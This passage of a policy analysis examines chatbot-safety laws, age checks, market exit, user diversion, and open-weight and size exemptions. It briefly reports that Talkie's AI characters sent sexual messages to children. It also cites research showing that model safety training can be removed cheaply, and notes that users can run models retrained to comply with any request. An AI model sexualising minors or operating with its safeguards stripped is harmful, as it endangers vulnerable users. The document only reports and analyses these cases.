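The effect of the chat laws may therefore depend heavily on Apple and Google. If the two companies required apps in their stores to have a crisis protocol or an age check, almost every small mobile operator would have to comply, including those that prosecutors would never notice. Google also runs Gemini, so it would be enforcing these requirements on its own competitors. The requirements would not reach operators that work only through a browser.

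Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce COPPA, while SB 243 also exposes companies to private lawsuits. Egelman recommends that future privacy laws allow private lawsuits but protect firms that pass a properly run certification. SB 243 offers no such protection, so a small operator cannot be sure of avoiding liability by passing a test.

### The incentive not to know

Many of these laws protect a child only once the operator knows the user is a child, which can discourage operators from finding out. COPPA limits this problem for services directed to children. The FTC decides which services those are by looking at their content, intended audience and actual audience, so the operator of a cartoon game cannot avoid the law by never asking about age. If a service is directed to children but they are not its main audience, the operator may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only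 to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, with no preset adult age and no encouragement to lie.

For any other service, the duties begin when it has actual knowledge that a user is a child. Egelman argues that this standard discourages platforms and advertising companies from checking users' ages, even when they have the information to do so. YouTube had required account holders to be at least 13, but the FTC used YouTube's sales pitches to advertisers as evidence that it knew children were watching. A chat operator that advertises its popularity with schoolchildren would take the same risk.

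The chat laws use several different tests, and they reward ignorance to different degrees.

| Rule | When duties toward minors apply | What an operator gains by not learning ages |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA, general services | It actually knows the user is under 13 | It avoids the duties |
| SB 243 | It knows the user is a minor | It avoids the duties toward minors |
| Most other state chat laws | It knows or has reason to know | Little, if the signs are plain |
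| Colorado | It must make reasonable efforts to estimate age | Nothing, since failing to try is a violation |
| SB 1119 | Unless it has determined that the user is an adult | Nothing, since it must treat the user as a child |

SB 243 has the weakest test of the chat laws, and the cheapest to satisfy. An operator of any size can avoid the duties toward minors by not asking users' ages, so those duties should drive out few small firms, but they also protect few children. SB 1119 reverses the default. This gives children more protection, but small operators can no longer avoid the duties for free and have to pay for age checks, offer a product suited to children or turn minors away.

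"Reason to know" falls in between, and it could burden large operators more. A company that stores years of conversations about homework and school has more evidence of a user's age than a small app that keeps no history. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. A startup with little data cannot easily do the same, but it also has less information that a court could say it ignored. Colorado's standard could work against the startup. If courts judge what is "commercially reasonable" by what the leading companies do, small operators may have to buy technology that the leaders built for themselves.

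Checking ages could itself create a problem under COPPA. In its 2025 amendments, the FTC declined to let operators collect a child's photograph for age estimation without parental consent. It also said that getting age information from a reliable third party, rather than the child, would not count as collecting the child's personal information. That favoured age signals from an operating system over face scans, and so favoured small operators with mobile apps over those that run only on the web.

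Even the device signal leaves operators some reason not to look for signs that a user is a child. A parent may have set up a phone with an adult's age before giving it to a ten-year-old, who then tells a chatbot about her fourth-grade teacher. An operator that analyses conversations closely is more likely to notice, and then has to act. One that relies on the signal alone spends less and can more plausibly say it did not know she was a child.

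## Operators that leave and users who go elsewhere

An operator that comes under a chat law can comply, shut out minors, block the whole state or country, close, or ignore the law. Since 9 March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required chat products to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from under-18s, with fines of up to A$49.5 million (US$35 million). A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products (*Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*, 2026). Nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 filtered the material for everyone or planned to block Australians, and 30 had taken no visible steps.

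The companies behind most of the large assistants were preparing to comply, although Grok had neither age checks nor text filters. Three quarters of the companion apps had no compliance measures in place or planned. Many small operators were therefore ignoring the rules, as many developers of children's apps ignored COPPA. The review relied on public statements, replies to test prompts and answers from the companies, so it may have missed some private preparations.

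In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to four companion apps, and all four then made or promised changes. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians, Chai replaced free chat with a subscription, and Nomi promised further checks. According to Digital Policy Alert, Chub AI had reported by 23 March 2026 that it had blocked Australian users. Chub AI's lack of safety or moderation staff might explain why it left, but Nomi had none either and stayed.

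### Blocking a country

The UK's Online Safety Act has led several small services to block British users. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains that the Act covers search engines and services where users share content, so a chatbot that only talks to its user can fall outside it. Janitor AI, a platform for building chatbot characters, concluded that the Act did apply to it. Its *FAQ* (2025) attributes the UK block to "not introducing age-gating".

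That was the company's choice, and its own account suggests that confusion was a reason as well as cost. JikGuard's *Some game firms are struggling with the complexities* quotes a company blog post whose writer admitted badly misunderstanding what the Act required. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, blamed cost more directly. In a notice to British users, quoted by Slashdot, it said compliance would require hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, plus a legal team it could not afford.

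These estimates come from firms defending an unpopular decision. Some announced exits also never happen. Willison (2025) quotes the operator of a hobby site who considered compliance impossible because the Act runs to 250 pages and its guidance to more than 3,000. The operator had scheduled a block but cancelled it after deciding that the legal risk was low.

A firm deciding whether to block a place makes the same break-even calculation as a firm deciding whether to close, but counts only the users who live there. Suppose the legal work for one country costs $50,000 in the first year, and each user there brings in $10 after running costs. An operator with fewer than 5,000 users there loses money that year by staying. Small operators should therefore leave small states first. An app might leave Idaho and keep serving California, even if California's law is more expensive to obey.

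Large firms leave too. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, complied with the UK Act for six months, then closed the site to new British users on 2 February 2026, 404 Media reported. According to Digital Watch, Aylo presented the move as a protest against how the UK enforces the Act. Aylo began blocking Australians in March, when Australia's codes took effect. The Australian regulator replied that porn providers had helped to write those codes, Biometric Update reported.

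### Shutting out minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that cap week by week, Fortune (2025) reported. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

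Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits from families of young users nor any internal safety research. Newsom had signed SB 243 sixteen days earlier, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. SB 243 was not yet in force and does not require anyone to exclude minors. The lawsuits and the prospect of stricter laws are therefore more likely causes than any existing legal duty, but the timing doesn't establish how much each contributed.

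The ban also replaced a more restrictive model that Character.AI had built to be safer for minors. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that adapted versions like this are better than bans. A teenager who still wants a companion now has to lie about their age or find another app.

### Where users go

The best evidence on diversion, meaning users moving from services that obey a rule to services that do not, comes from pornography sites. By January 2026, laws in 25 US states required these sites to check users' ages, and the Supreme Court had upheld Texas's law in June 2025 (*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, 2026). Pornhub blocked access in almost all of those states, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating there without checking ages.

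Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to estimate the effect of state age-verification laws. They used searches in other states to predict what people in states with a law would have searched for without it, then compared the prediction with actual searches. Three months after the laws began, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the prediction, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 23.6% above it. The 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reported consistent results across 3,200 estimates using different reasonable choices of data and method.

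Google scales each search term to its own peak, so the two large percentages don't show how many users switched sites. A 48% rise for XVideos does not mean that half of Pornhub's visitors went there. The data also don't include searchers' ages.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time instead of searches, using browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. They compared states where Pornhub had shut down with states where it had not. The records are tied to the device, so they include visits through a VPN. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were already on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued on complying sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Of the rest, 10 moved to non-complying sites and 10 stopped.

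Their estimates imply the following weekly minutes per device:

| Sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Other complying sites | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| XVideos and XNXX | 1.75 | about 2.2 |
| Other non-complying sites | 0.54 | about 0.6 |

The age-verification laws strengthened an incumbent that ignored them, WGCZ Holding, which owns both XVideos and XNXX. Its share of time on the top 25 sites rose from 37% to a little over half in the affected states, while Pornhub's fell from 30% to about 15%. In the American data, much less time moved than stayed, and almost all of the time that moved went to two sites that were already among the largest. Critics such as Techdirt, in *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025), instead describe a mass move to sketchier sites.

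The panel includes only adults, covers mostly desktop computers, and misses private browsing. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence of how minors reacted. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more, but households with children cut back more than households without.

A drop in traffic can easily be misread. Ofcom, the UK regulator, reports that UK visits to pornography sites have fallen by about a third since age checks became compulsory in July 2025. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, estimates that minors make up only about 7% of the audience, so keeping out every minor would explain only about a fifth of the fall. The rest must come from adults who stopped visiting, moved to sites that Ofcom's figure leaves out, or used a VPN that made them appear to be abroad.

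Chat products should lose a smaller share of their users than pornography sites in some cases and a larger share in others. Pornography sites are free and nearly interchangeable, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT for work has little reason to leave over a notice or a crisis message. People are more likely to leave when the law removes what they came for, such as romantic role-play, long sessions or, for the two million minors on Character.AI, chat itself. They could move to an app such as Dootchi, which offers lightly restricted role-play.

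### What market shares miss

Diversion can make a market look more concentrated than it is. In the invented market of four million users, the HHI rose from 3,360 to about 4,136 when the ten small firms closed and their 400,000 users moved to the three large ones.

Suppose instead that those 400,000 people scatter to hundreds of tiny foreign apps that no analyst tracks. The three large firms gain no users, but an analyst who counts only tracked firms sees a market of 3.6 million people, divided 55.6%, 27.8% and 16.7%, and calculates the same 4,136. If the analyst could count everyone, the index would be about 3,350, slightly lower than before the law.

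The error can also go in the opposite direction. In the pornography data, Pornhub's share of the time spent on complying sites fell from 59% before the laws to about 45% afterwards, because Pornhub, the leader, was the one that blocked access. An analyst who looked only at complying sites would conclude that the leader had lost share and would miss WGCZ Holding's gains. Measures of concentration after the chat laws take effect will need to include foreign and browser-only companion apps.

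### Whether users end up safer

Users who switch services may end up with less protection than they had before the law. At the time of eSafety's inquiry, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not refer users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm. A teenager who left Character.AI for one of them would have lost those referrals.

Whether users as a group are safer depends on how many move and how much worse off they are. Let m be the share who move, g the fall in risk for each person who stays, and l the rise in risk for each person who moves. Total risk falls if:

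(1 − m) × g > m × l

If a fifth of users move, the law does net harm only if each mover loses more than four times what each stayer gains. But some people who stay may avoid the protections. On the pornography sites that complied, people still spent about three fifths as much time as before, apparently by using VPNs. If three fifths of chat users avoided the protections this way and a fifth moved, only a fifth would benefit, and the law would do net harm if each mover lost more than each protected user gained. However, a chat user who avoided an age check with a VPN would still be using the same product, including any safeguards the operator applied everywhere.

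The formula treats every user as equally at risk, which probably makes the law look more beneficial than it is. A teenager who wants to talk about suicide without a parent finding out has more reason than most users to leave a service that might tell their parents. If the most vulnerable users are the most likely to switch services, even a small number switching could undo much of the law's benefit.

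### Models on a home computer

Anyone with a capable computer can avoid operators altogether by downloading an open-weight model and talking to it offline. The chat laws bind operators, and someone who runs a model alone has no operator (how the laws treat the model's publisher is a separate matter). No company can detect a crisis, limit hours of use or report a referral, and traffic estimates don't include the conversation.

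A model run at home keeps its safety training, but a user can choose a version that someone has retrained to comply with any request. Running a model at home takes some skill and equipment, so a ten-year-old is unlikely to do it, though a determined sixteen-year-old might. A company that packages such models in an easy app might count as an operator, but courts have not yet decided when it would.

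### What app stores and payment firms can do

Defenders of the laws can reply that partial coverage still reaches most users, because a few large assistants draw most of the traffic. Children also mostly use assistants. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. If the large assistants comply, the laws will cover most children who talk to a chatbot, although the 8% who have used a companion amount to some 200,000 children in Australia alone.

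Regulators can also act through the companies that operators rely on to reach users. Australia's regulator has threatened to use search engines and app stores against services that ignore its codes. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* explains that a UK court can order internet providers to block a site that keeps breaking the law. Ofcom approached 25 high-risk adult and messaging services in 2026. Several began adopting a tool that detects intimate images shared without consent, and several others blocked British users.

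The largest companion-app removal of 2026 came in late November, when Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Reuters, *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Apple acted after reporters asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as its reason (IANS, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). Talkie was rated adults-only but let users state their own age. Within days, Talkie had also blocked web users in Australia and the UK (Cedar News, *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation*, 2026).

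Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong. The app and its Chinese version brought in more than 60% of the company's income in 2024. ChinaTechNews, in *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026), cites an estimate of 11 million monthly users in October, well below the 30 million that a Chinese market review gave for July. Apple's decision to remove the app reached more people than most regulators could. But Google Play, where Talkie had more than 50 million downloads, was still offering it on the Tuesday of that week.

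Age signals from devices would close one way around the laws, because a VPN changes a user's apparent location but not the age stored on the phone. Brown and colleagues note that these signals would not stop people from switching to services that ignore them.

Payment firms have leverage over any operator that charges its users. Chai's move to subscriptions makes it more exposed to this pressure, whereas a free app funded by advertising has no card payments to cut off. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper article about videos of child abuse on the site, and Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders. Brown and colleagues cite research by Madio and others that found viewers then moved to competing sites, so pressure on one company moved part of the audience without making the rest of the market safer.

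## Exemptions for open-weight models and small firms

Legislators can keep small operators from leaving the market by exempting them from part of a law. Some AI laws require less of companies that publish their models or software for anyone to use and change, and others require less of companies whose revenue, staff or use of computing power falls below a threshold. Both kinds of exemption mostly help developers, but the chat laws apply to operators.

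### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained file, and a system is what a person uses, such as an app that passes questions to the model and displays its answers.

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from the Act, unless they are high-risk (used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring), involve practices that Article 5 bans, or fall under Article 50, which contains the chat disclosure duty. Chatbots fall under Article 50 because they interact directly with people, so their publishers gain almost nothing from the exclusion. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Article 50 duties still apply to open-source systems. The duties do not apply to companies that publish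 only a component, such as a model or a dataset.

Article 53 requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Publishers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they make public its weights, its architecture and information on its use. A downloadable model whose licence forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. Article 54 also exempts open-model publishers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

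The relief for open-weight models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The publisher of a systemic-risk model must meet all four documentation duties, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The last duty is hard to apply to weights that anyone can download.

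The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 but left these open-source clauses unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also added to Article 5 a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on marketing systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from this ban, which matters for companion apps that generate pictures.

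### Size thresholds

The best-known size thresholds are in two American laws on large-scale safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York took the revenue figure from California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

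Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, smaller frontier developers have lighter duties than large ones and face no civil penalties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A smaller frontier developer must provide a short report with each model, covering details such as its languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The civil penalties for large developers are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

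New York's RAISE Act adds the revenue of affiliated companies to a developer's own, so a large group cannot avoid the law by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. The act has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. The act exempts only academic research at New York's universities and Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

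MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes an original version of New York's law that combined the computing limit with a training cost above $100 million. The revenue test that replaced the cost test is easier to check, but it measures sales rather than danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing could count as large under a cost test but is small under the revenue test.

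Among the chat laws, SB 243 has no threshold, and SB 1119 has one only for audits. China's rules for companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, do not exempt small providers. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), every provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that an app has completed the assessment before they list it. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so a start-up that sells companionship may face more requirements than a far larger company that sells a general assistant.

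The AI Act's relief for small firms mostly simplifies paperwork that is required for high-risk systems but not for ordinary chatbots. Its lower fines are more useful to chatbot developers. The Omnibus extended them beyond small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". According to the Council of the European Union's summary of the Commission's definition, these are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

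| Law | Who gets relief | Relief from | Level or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | Publishers of open-source systems | The Act as a whole | No relief for high-risk systems, banned practices or Article 50 systems |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 | Publishers of open general-purpose models | Two of four documentation duties; an EU representative | Lost with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
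| AI Act, fines | Small and medium-sized firms; small mid-caps | The higher of two maximum fines | Fewer than 750 employees, plus a limit on turnover or balance sheet |
| SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Publishing a safety framework | Revenue up to $500 million |
| RAISE Act | Smaller frontier developers | Safety framework, risk summaries, regulator's costs, civil penalties | Revenue up to $500 million |
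| SB 1119 | Smaller operators | Independent audits until 2032 | Revenue under $500 million |
| SB 243 | Nobody by size | Nothing | None |
| China's companion rules | Nobody by size | Nothing | Extra assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

### A start-up with a downloaded model

Suppose three people build a companion app. They download an open-weight model from a large developer, retrain it to play characters, and sell the app under their own brand in Europe, California and New York. The model falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and has a fully open licence.

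The developer has few obligations. In the EU, it needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Its model is too small to fall under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 243 applies only to operators, and publishing a model file probably does not make the developer an operator. If it also ran a public chat page for the model, it would be an operator for that page.

The start-up is an operator everywhere. In the EU it is also the app's provider, and under the European Commission's guidelines it would be even if the app were free. It must therefore tell users, by their first interaction, that they are talking to a machine. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible and taking cost into account. The Commission encourages model developers to build this marking into their models, but the start-up must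 make sure it works in the finished app. Publishing the app's code under an open-source licence would not remove either duty.

In California, the start-up must meet all of SB 243's requirements, including a crisis protocol and, from July 2027, yearly reports. *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* (Creativity Machine, 2026) points out that the law also requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal thoughts, so the founders could not rely on a list of alarming words they made up themselves. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require the start-up to either exclude minors or protect them, though its size exempts it from the audit until 2032.

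New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* notes that the law is unclear on whether one faulty AI companion that reaches ten users counts as one violation or ten. Even if it counts as one, a start-up with $400,000 in yearly revenue could owe a full year's revenue after 27 days.

Retraining a model adds to the start-up's safety work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so the founders would need to test their characters again after each round of retraining. They would also have to arrange their own crisis detection, with help from free tools such as Llama Guard. Because the open model's developer is exempt, it need not give them the documentation that builders on closed models receive, though the architecture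 and usage information it must publish replaces some of it.

Downloading an open-weight model can make a start-up cheaper to run and less dependent on the model's developer, but it does not exempt the start-up from any duty in the chat laws. The start-up pays no usage fee to a possible competitor, and nobody can retire the model without its agreement. The model also changes only when the start-up changes it, so a developer's update cannot trigger a new risk assessment under SB 1119.

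### What open-weight exemptions gain and lose

Supporters of open weights mainly argue that they help competition. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 letter in which model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations said that open weights help customers avoid depending on one supplier. Xu and colleagues also cite more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are files on a sharing site, not products or users, but they show that many people can adapt a model once its weights are public. A small operator that can download a good model has an alternative if a developer raises its prices.

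Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can test a published model without its developer's permission, study its internal workings, and repeat one another's experiments on the same file, whereas a model accessed through a company's service can change between tests. This is a better argument for publishing weights than for the exemption, because the exemption lets developers omit documentation that would help the same researchers.

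The exemption for open-weight models does not seem to determine whether the leading companies release their weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but offered Muse Spark, its 2026 model, only through its own apps and a paid interface. The EU's lighter duties for open-weight models were already in force, though a frontier model would probably have exceeded the systemic-risk threshold and would not have qualified. The exemption matters more for smaller models, which a three-person company can also afford to run.

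A law could instead require developers to be open, but Xu and colleagues show how that might backfire. In their model, a developer sometimes charges a low fee early on because an operator that gains experience with its AI model is likely to stay. If the law requires full openness, the operator can adopt a rival's AI model so easily that it will leave anyway. The developer then charges more at the start, and operators may invest less in adapting the AI model. This happens only under certain conditions, and the effect can disappear if operators can carry their experience over to a rival's AI model. An exemption avoids the problem because each developer still chooses how open to be.

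The main objection to exempting open-weight models is that anyone can remove their safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. This is less of a risk to users when a company offers the altered model to the public, because the law can punish the company, than when people run the model at home and no operator has a legal duty to them.

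The objection is more serious for large-scale safety, since one person using a model with its safeguards removed could cause severe harm without offering a chat product. The AI Act addresses this by ending its open-weight exemptions for models classed as posing systemic risk, which it identifies partly by a threshold for training compute. But compute is a rough measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold.

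The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so exempting open models helps challengers to the American leaders and in that sense works against entrenchment. But those challengers are often very large companies themselves. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights and charges companies for hosting the models on its cloud. OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models alongside its closed ones. An exemption based on a licence can therefore benefit one of the largest companies in the market.

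Article 54 also makes oversight harder, because it exempts a Chinese publisher of a smaller open model from having anyone in the EU to answer regulators' questions. A start-up can run such a model on its own servers without sending its users' conversations to China, but it inherits whatever the developer trained into the model. Withdrawing the exemption would do little about copies people have already downloaded. It might also lead publishers to block European customers, and small operators would then lose a cheap supplier.

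### Harm to users does not depend on firm size

Size exemptions face a simpler objection. A teenager in crisis needs the same help from an app with 5,000 users as from ChatGPT.

The number of people at risk depends on a service's size. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, a hundred small apps with 10,000 weekly users each would have about 1,500 such users in total. A law that covered ChatGPT but exempted all hundred apps would still cover nearly all of these at-risk users.

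That comparison probably makes exemptions look safer than they are. Companion apps may attract lonelier people than general assistants do. Exempt apps would also draw users who dislike the protections elsewhere, and these could include the people most determined to avoid a crisis referral. Such users currently have to find an operator that breaks the law or is beyond its reach, but an exemption would let them use one that operates legally.

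How much safety an exemption gives up depends on which duties it covers. A crisis message protects users directly and costs little, while an audit protects them indirectly and has a large fixed cost. Under SB 1119, small operators that admit children are exempt from the audit but must still provide the protections. This exemption gives up less safety for each dollar it saves a small firm than an exemption from the whole law would.

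### How a threshold can keep firms small

A size threshold can discourage growth, because a firm that crosses it takes on new costs all at once. In France, for example, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many French firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop just above. They estimated that the cost of the laws to covered firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

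"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that French labor rules that start at 50 employees cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained from the rules, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost. These estimates depend on an economic model, so they are less certain than the observed clustering of firms just below 50 employees.

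Chat companies would face the same incentive if a law set its threshold low. In the earlier break-even example, an operator earned $12 a year from each user and the law imposed a fixed cost of $500,000. If the law exempted operators with up to 50,000 users, an operator at that limit would earn $600,000. An operator slightly over the limit would earn about $100,000 and would need roughly 91,700 users to get back to $600,000.

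An operator that crosses a threshold of T users needs T + F/m users to recover its earlier profit, where F is the fixed cost and m is the margin per user. With these figures, F/m is about 41,700 users at any threshold, which means growth of 83% for an operator with 50,000 users but only 0.4% for one with 10 million. A company close to $500 million in revenue is therefore unlikely to stay small to avoid California's audit, since even a $100,000 audit would cost 0.02% of its revenue. The weakness of a threshold that high is that it exempts nearly every company except the largest.

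If crossing the threshold also added a cost of $2 per user, the operator at 10 million users would need to grow to about 12.05 million, or by 20%, to recover. Legislators can avoid this for a fee or levy by charging it only on users above the threshold, but that makes no sense for a crisis referral.

### Alternatives to exemptions

A law can give small firms more time to comply instead of a full exemption, but the extra time helps incumbents if it goes only to products already on the market. Article 50's duty to mark AI-generated text applied from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus gave existing systems until 2 December. A company that launched in September had to comply at once, while its established rivals had three more months. If the extra time were counted from each product's launch, or from the day it reached a certain number of users, newcomers would benefit instead.

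Lower fines reduce the risk of entering a market without excusing any firm from a duty. Before the Omnibus, a firm whose turnover passed €50 million could lose the lower limit, raising its maximum fine for a breach of Article 50 from €1.5 million (3% of turnover) to €15 million. The lower limit now also covers small mid-caps, so the jump comes at €150 million in turnover, from €4.5 million to €15 million. The European Union cited the difficulties of firms that outgrow the small-firm definition as a reason for the change. Lower fines don't reduce the cost of compliance itself, which a careful start-up pays even if it is never fined.

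The AI Act also provides for "sandboxes", where a regulator supervises tests of new products. Small firms can join for free, and those that follow the agreed plan in good faith face no administrative fines, though they remain liable for harm to others. Each EU country must have access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus also allows an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to small firms. It covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms, so a start-up that builds on a downloaded model would ordinarily have to apply to a national sandbox. *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for app companies, cautions that the value of the EU-level sandbox depends on entry requirements that the EU has not yet fully specified.

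Small operators could also share the cost of audits. Suppose 20 start-ups use the same model and the same crisis filter. If one auditor examined both for $100,000, each start-up would pay $5,000, plus the cost of a shorter check on its own app. Each app would still need that check because retraining can weaken a model's safeguards and an operator may fail to switch on a filter, as many makers of children's apps failed to use the privacy settings supplied to them. Closed developers could commission such audits and spread the cost through their fees. The publisher of a free model earns nothing from each download, so the operators together or a public body would probably have to pay for audits of open-weight models.

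## How large companies influence the rules

Companies lobby the legislators who write duties, thresholds and exemptions, so a company can gain from a law's wording as well as from the costs it imposes. If a statute's definition of "chatbot" leaves out one company's product, that company gains an advantage over every rival the statute covers. Regulatory capture is the usual term for a regulated industry shaping a rule to serve itself.

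Lobbying entrenches large firms only when it produces a law that relieves them of a duty but still binds their competitors. When an industry persuades legislators to drop a duty for everyone, users lose a protection, but small operators save money too, often more per user than large ones do.

### California's two bills of 2025

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, a stricter rival to SB 243, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon.

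TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying for the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000. On the other side, the child-safety group Common Sense Media reported about $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These totals cover every bill the groups worked on, and they exclude the summer, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

The industry groups first opposed both bills. Legislators then removed independent audits from SB 243, exempted some video-game characters and smart speakers, and delayed some requirements. Several trade groups came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, while Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's pediatricians withdrew their support. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

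Startups that rent their models would have found AB 1064, like Connecticut's law, especially hard to obey, so the bill would have suited the largest firms if they had wanted to hurt small rivals. The large firms' trade groups fought it anyway, perhaps because their members had the most young users to lose.

The compromise on SB 243 divided the industry partly by size. The American Innovators Network, the startup lobby, asked Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 invited speculative lawsuits that smaller companies would find hard to absorb. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which speak for much larger companies, found the bill reasonable.

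### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

Californians can also pass laws by popular vote. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their competing ballot initiatives in favour of a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media's announcement (2026), it would have required age checks, yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The announcement described enforcement by the attorney general and did not mention a right for families to sue.

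Other child-safety and civil society groups objected, some in an open letter titled *Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California*. The California Chamber of Commerce also wanted the legislature to handle the matter. By April the two sponsors had paused the initiative but kept its campaign committee open.

SB 1119 and its Assembly twin, AB 2023, are intended to build on the joint ballot initiative's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). This is OpenAI's best-documented influence on the law. But Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, says it wrote the joint initiative, so the framework was not simply OpenAI's. A company that can afford a ballot campaign also has bargaining power that a startup lacks, because legislators know the initiative could return if they do nothing.

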